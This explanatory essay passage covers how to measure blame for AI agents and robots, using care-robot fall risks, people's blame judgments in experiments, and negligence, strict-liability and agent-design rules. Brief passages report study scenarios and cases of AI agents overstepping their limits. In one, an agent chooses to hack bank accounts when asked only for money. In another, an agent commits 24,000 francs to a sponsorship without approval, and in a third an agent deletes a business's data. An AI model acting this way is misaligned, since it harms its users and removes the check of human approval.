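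S's score is low but not zero, even though lifting had the higher expected value. The score measures the agent's contribution to one bad outcome and doesn't count the good that the action might do. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one has a score of 1 for that death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as only one part of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

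Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. S would lift the patient even if lifting had no effect on falls, so it doesn't intend the fall. The aggressive robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game does intend the human's loss, because it points to the wrong button only to make the human lose. This rough test can fail when an agent has several aims. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still have planted it if it could kill only one of them, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Their full definition avoids this by testing sets of outcomes together.

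Foresight can also earn an agent credit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would compare a good action with a default, so that nobody deserves praise merely for not shooting someone. If lifting is the default on the ward and the costs are equal, F has a praiseworthiness of 0.30 for calling a nurse and so keeping the patient with low pressure from falling. S can't earn this praise because it never has a reason to call.

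The formula works less well for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if at least 10 of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he does too, and his own score is close to 0 because his choice made almost no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score the whole group first, according to how much the fishermen could have reduced the risk by coordinating and how hard that would have been. They then divide the group's score among its members using the *Shapley value* from game theory, which averages how much each member adds to the score over every order in which the group could assemble. In a second example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wants passed. One member who voted no gets 0.073 out of a group score of 0.390. If changing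 her vote had been easier, she would have got 0.120.

The same method can divide blame between the companies behind a robot. Suppose S could have used a blood pressure cuff if its developer had written the software and the hospital had bought the cuff, both at negligible cost. Together they could have cut the average risk of a fall from 0.05 to 0.02, but neither could have reduced the risk alone. The pair then has a blame score of 0.03, and each gets 0.015.

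### What the agent should have known

So far the scores have used the agent's own probabilities, which is sometimes far too generous. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who drinks several beers, drives and runs over a pedestrian. He may have sincerely believed that an accident was unlikely, but that doesn't excuse him. In another example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. The drug's literature warned of this risk, but the doctor was too lazy to read it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would score the doctor by the probabilities he would have had after reading the warnings. Their formula works with any set of probabilities, so someone has to decide which set is fair.

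In such cases, Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates the earlier failure to find something out, which she calls the "benighting act", from the harmful act that the agent later commits in ignorance. The doctor's benighting act is leaving the warnings unread, and his later act is prescribing the drug. The question is whether he is to blame for both or only for the first.

The two answers give the robots very different scores. Suppose S has a working cuff that takes almost no effort to use, but it lifts a patient with low pressure without checking. Judged by the 0.32 risk it should have known about, S scores 0.32 − 0.02 = 0.30 for the lift, just as F would. But when S decided not to check, it couldn't have known that this patient had low pressure. As far as it could tell, lifting her without checking carried a risk of 0.05, while checking and acting on the result carried an average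 risk of 0.02. The benighting act by itself therefore scores only 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

Nine times in ten, the unchecked patient has normal pressure, and then the lift scores 0 even by the probabilities S should have had. The lift's average score over all patients is therefore 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.03, the same as the score for not checking. But scoring the lift makes S's blame depend on luck, because it varies with which patient was in the bed, while scoring the neglect blames S equally every time. Scoring the neglect seems fairer for judging the robot, since its conduct was the same in each case, though a patient who has fallen may reasonably care more about the score for the lift.

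S's ignorance on the ward with the misleading records is harder to judge. S estimated the risk at 0.02, which gives a score of 0, but the true risk was 0.17, which gives 0.15. The higher score applies to S if it had information that should have made it distrust the records, and to its designers if only they had that information.

What an agent should have known also depends on what it could work out. People don't blame a beginner at chess for missing a forced win. One reasonable choice is to judge the agent by the probabilities that the best program for its machine would have reached. The agent would then be to blame only for errors it could have avoided on that machine, and for harms it predicted and still caused.

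### How people blame machines

People may not assign blame as these formulas describe. Stuart and Kneer tested this with a story about a potato farm whose manager, Jarvis, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The story had 12 versions. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The season was either dry, and many people fell ill, or rainy, and nobody was harmed. Each of the 513 American participants read one version and rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

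Knowledge had the largest effect on both ratings. It accounted for about a fifth of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while no other factor or combination of factors accounted for more than 4%. Participants were as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as that it "had information" about it, although they could have chosen the more cautious wording.

Surprisingly, people blamed the robot less than the human or the company when the pollution made people ill. When Jarvis knew about the pollution, they also blamed the robot less if people fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that real harm makes people look for a human to blame. They worry that a robot learning from people's blame could come to prefer actions that risk more harm. The second comparison only just reached statistical significance and comes from a single story, so it needs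 repeating before anyone relies on it. The story also leaves open whether an ignorant Jarvis should have known about the pollution.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to testing that. In its stories, an AI system hacks bank accounts for a user, and participants rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, the user averaged 87 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI averaged 74 and the user 50. Participants also thought the AI was better able to foresee the harm when it chose to hack, although it hacked the accounts in both cases. They blamed humans more than AIs in the same position. A human who chose to hack after an AI asked for money averaged 94.

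Another experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, safety tests had revealed that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests. Participants rated the developer who had seen the results as better able to foresee the harm (81 versus 62), but gave the two developers similar blame (78 and 82). People seem to consider skipping safety tests about as bad as ignoring their results. The comparison is imperfect because the user ordered the hacking in the first version but asked only for money in the second.

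Courts can't make an AI system pay, so it matters where its share of the blame goes. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm, such as an AI agent deleting a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

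One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed the shares to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, leaving none for the AI. If the loss were $100,000 and compensation were reduced by the victim's share of fault, the victim would receive $75,000 instead of $90,000. If a company should answer for everything its AI does, jurors moved some of the AI's fault to the wrong party in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. This is partly because jurors raised everyone's share in proportion. If proportional increases are treated as correct, the figure is 27%.

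The jurors were more consistent about people and companies. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so. After the jurors had removed the AI, a party that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault as one that met fewer in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have given about 58%.

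### Whose foresight the law examines

Since neither S nor F can pay damages, legal liability falls on the people and companies behind them, who can often foresee harm on a scale that the robots can't. Each lift by S carries a small risk, but a hospital that chooses S for 10,000 patients can expect about 500 falls, compared with 200 if it chooses F. If the robots cost the same, the hospital's degree of blameworthiness for having more than 350 falls is close to 1, because that outcome is almost certain with S and almost impossible with F.

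The law of *negligence* makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. It generally covers only harm of a kind they could have foreseen, a limit that is hard to apply to AI agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that a developer can't predict which false statement a language model will invent, and a user can't predict the steps an agent will take. Courts could ask instead whether harms of that general kind were foreseeable. Yao thinks this helps to show that somebody had a duty of care, but doesn't settle how to divide the fault.

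Legal scholars have proposed using the machine's own foresight to decide what people could have foreseen. In *The Reasonable Algorithm* (2018), Karni Chagal-Feferkorn argued that courts should treat an algorithm's capacity to process information as its user's own when they decide what was foreseeable. On this view, a hospital that uses F could have foreseen whatever F could predict. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies a similar idea to developers. It compares an AI system's warnings and risk scores to the internal memos that courts used against Ford over the Pinto car's fuel system. If a system's logs contain a prediction of a harm, its developer can't credibly claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

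Logged warnings are good evidence of what could be foreseen when they are specific. Zhao and colleagues' forecasting model warned twice about pouring water beside a live power strip, and that record would have been good evidence against whoever had set the gate to let the second attempt through. But warnings are often wrong. If a system flags 5% of a million harmless actions, its logs will contain 50,000 false alarms, and after an accident the one correct warning will look much more obvious than it was. A court should therefore also ask how often such warnings were right.

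Mukherjee and Chang would go further and count the "embedded knowledge" in a model's training data as something the developer should have known. They accept that courts would have to work out the limits. Without strict limits, the developer of a large language model would be presumed to foresee almost every danger anyone has described online, so foreseeability would no longer separate careful developers from careless ones.

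Yao's *Reasonable Agent Standard* relies less on forecasts. It requires developers to build four things into an agent:

- Before a high-risk action, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get a person's confirmation.
- When it gives advice that someone might rely on, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
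- It must keep tamper-evident records of its instructions, actions and approvals.

In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A rule requiring confirmation of large payments would have prevented this without anyone having to predict that particular mistake.

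The standard would help S too. If S had to ask a nurse before each lift and disclose that it hadn't measured the patient's blood pressure, the nurse could take a reading. S would become safer without being able to foresee anything more, although the nurse would have less time for other patients. Yao thinks courts can apply the standard fairly easily, since they can check whether an agent has these features without understanding its neural network. However, an agent could have all four features and still make terrible predictions. It also has to predict some consequences to recognise which actions are high-risk.

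The fourth requirement addresses the risk that developers might stop keeping logs if courts use them as evidence. Yao would let courts treat missing records as evidence of a defective design and draw conclusions against whoever controlled the records. California has already limited a related excuse through AB 316, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

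### Asking more of abler agents

American law already expects more of people with special skills. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers what would happen if courts applied this rule to AI agents. An agent built for medicine would have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same medical work. Kolt thinks this could discourage companies such as OpenAI and Google from building specialised agents. Smaller companies with fewer resources might then build them instead, and less safely.

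This could happen with the care robots. Suppose F's sensor misses one low reading in a hundred and F lifts those patients. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 have low pressure, so F wrongly lifts 10 of them and about 3 fall. F's patients have about 203 falls in all, including falls while waiting for a nurse, and S's patients have 500. The table compares three rules for deciding which falls a robot's maker must pay for.

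| The maker pays for | S's maker | F's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Falls that its own robot should have foreseen | 0 | 3 |
| Every fall | 500 | 203 |
| Falls beyond the number F would have had | 297 | 0 |

The first rule gives companies a reason to leave the sensor out, because F's maker pays for a few mistakes while S's maker pays nothing, even though S causes about 300 more falls.

One reply is that this reason is weak, because a more capable agent that uses its foresight would deserve little blame. F's degree of blameworthiness is 0 for nearly all its falls. Still, 3 is more than 0, and a company might also worry that a jury would blame F for falls it couldn't have prevented.

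A better reply is that a maker's duty can extend beyond what its robot is able to do. Kolt suggests assigning liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources for compensating victims. Under this test, a large developer could not escape liability by selling a less capable robot, because it could have built a better one. Kolt also quotes Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's principle that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI. If a careful nurse would measure blood pressure before lifting a patient, a hospital can't excuse S by saying that S has no cuff.

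The third rule in the table applies this by comparing S with a better robot that its maker could have built. The rule removes the incentive to leave out the sensor, but courts would have to decide which better robots were affordable and which of S's falls F would have prevented.

The second rule is a form of *strict liability*, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless or could have foreseen the harm. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the European Union will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no US state has enacted such a rule for AI products. The rule rewards better foresight, since F's maker pays for 297 fewer falls than S's. A traditional argument for strict liability is that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all their customers.

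Strict liability could still discourage a company from selling any robot. If the hospital used no robot and every patient waited for a nurse, about 200 of the 10,000 would fall, and no robot maker would pay for those falls. With F, almost as many patients fall (203) and most get out of bed sooner, but its maker would have to pay for every fall. Whether the company would still build F depends on how much hospitals will pay to get patients up sooner.
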